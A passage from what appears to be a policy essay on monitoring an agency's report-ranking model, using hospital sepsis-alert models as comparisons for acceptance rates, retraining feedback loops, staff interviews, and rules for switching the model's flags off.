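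Acceptance rates are harder to interpret. At another hospital system, nurses passed on about 55% of a sepsis model's alerts to doctors, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. That could mean that nurses were filtering out false alarms, or that they were ignoring patients who needed help. If the rate rose to 80%, the model might have improved or the nurses might have stopped checking. To distinguish between these explanations, someone has to review a sample of both the alerts nurses passed on and the ones they didn't.

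Monitoring data can also mislead the developers who update the model. Sendak and colleagues warn that Sepsis Watch may prompt treatment for patients who would never have developed sepsis, which complicates retraining. The agency would have a similar problem if it counted a report as important whenever analysts used it. Analysts are more likely to use the reports the model shows them first, so the next version would partly learn from the current version's ranking. Adding the random sample to the training data would help, as long as the agency kept a separate random sample for testing.

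Logs can show that analysts have stopped opening the originals, but researchers have to ask them why. At Duke, feedback from a small group of nurses after one month led to several changes in the workflow, and later interviews took place once people had had time to form habits. The agency could likewise hold short interviews after one month and fuller ones after four, and include anyone who has stopped using the model in the fuller interviews. It should interview people again after every new version, when a signal changes for no obvious reason, and within days of a serious error. Once a year, it should also talk to recent recruits who have never worked without the model, because they may not know what a missed report looks like.

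Interviews can also give the agency reason to reconsider the decision. In a one-page description of its model, Duke tells hospitals to stop using it if clinical staff raise concerns about how people are using it, or if its performance deteriorates. Taken literally, the first condition would let a single complaint end the programme. The agency could instead require a test within two weeks whenever two analysts separately describe the same kind of failure, and stop showing flags for that type of report in the meantime.

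Reopening the decision in light of new evidence won't always lead the agency to withdraw the model. If recall has fallen only for phone calls, the agency can run the model on those without showing analysts its flags, and keep using it as before for shipping records. Any supervisor should be able to switch the flags off immediately, but only the director should be able to switch them back on, and only after the model has passed a new test, even if analysts want it back sooner.
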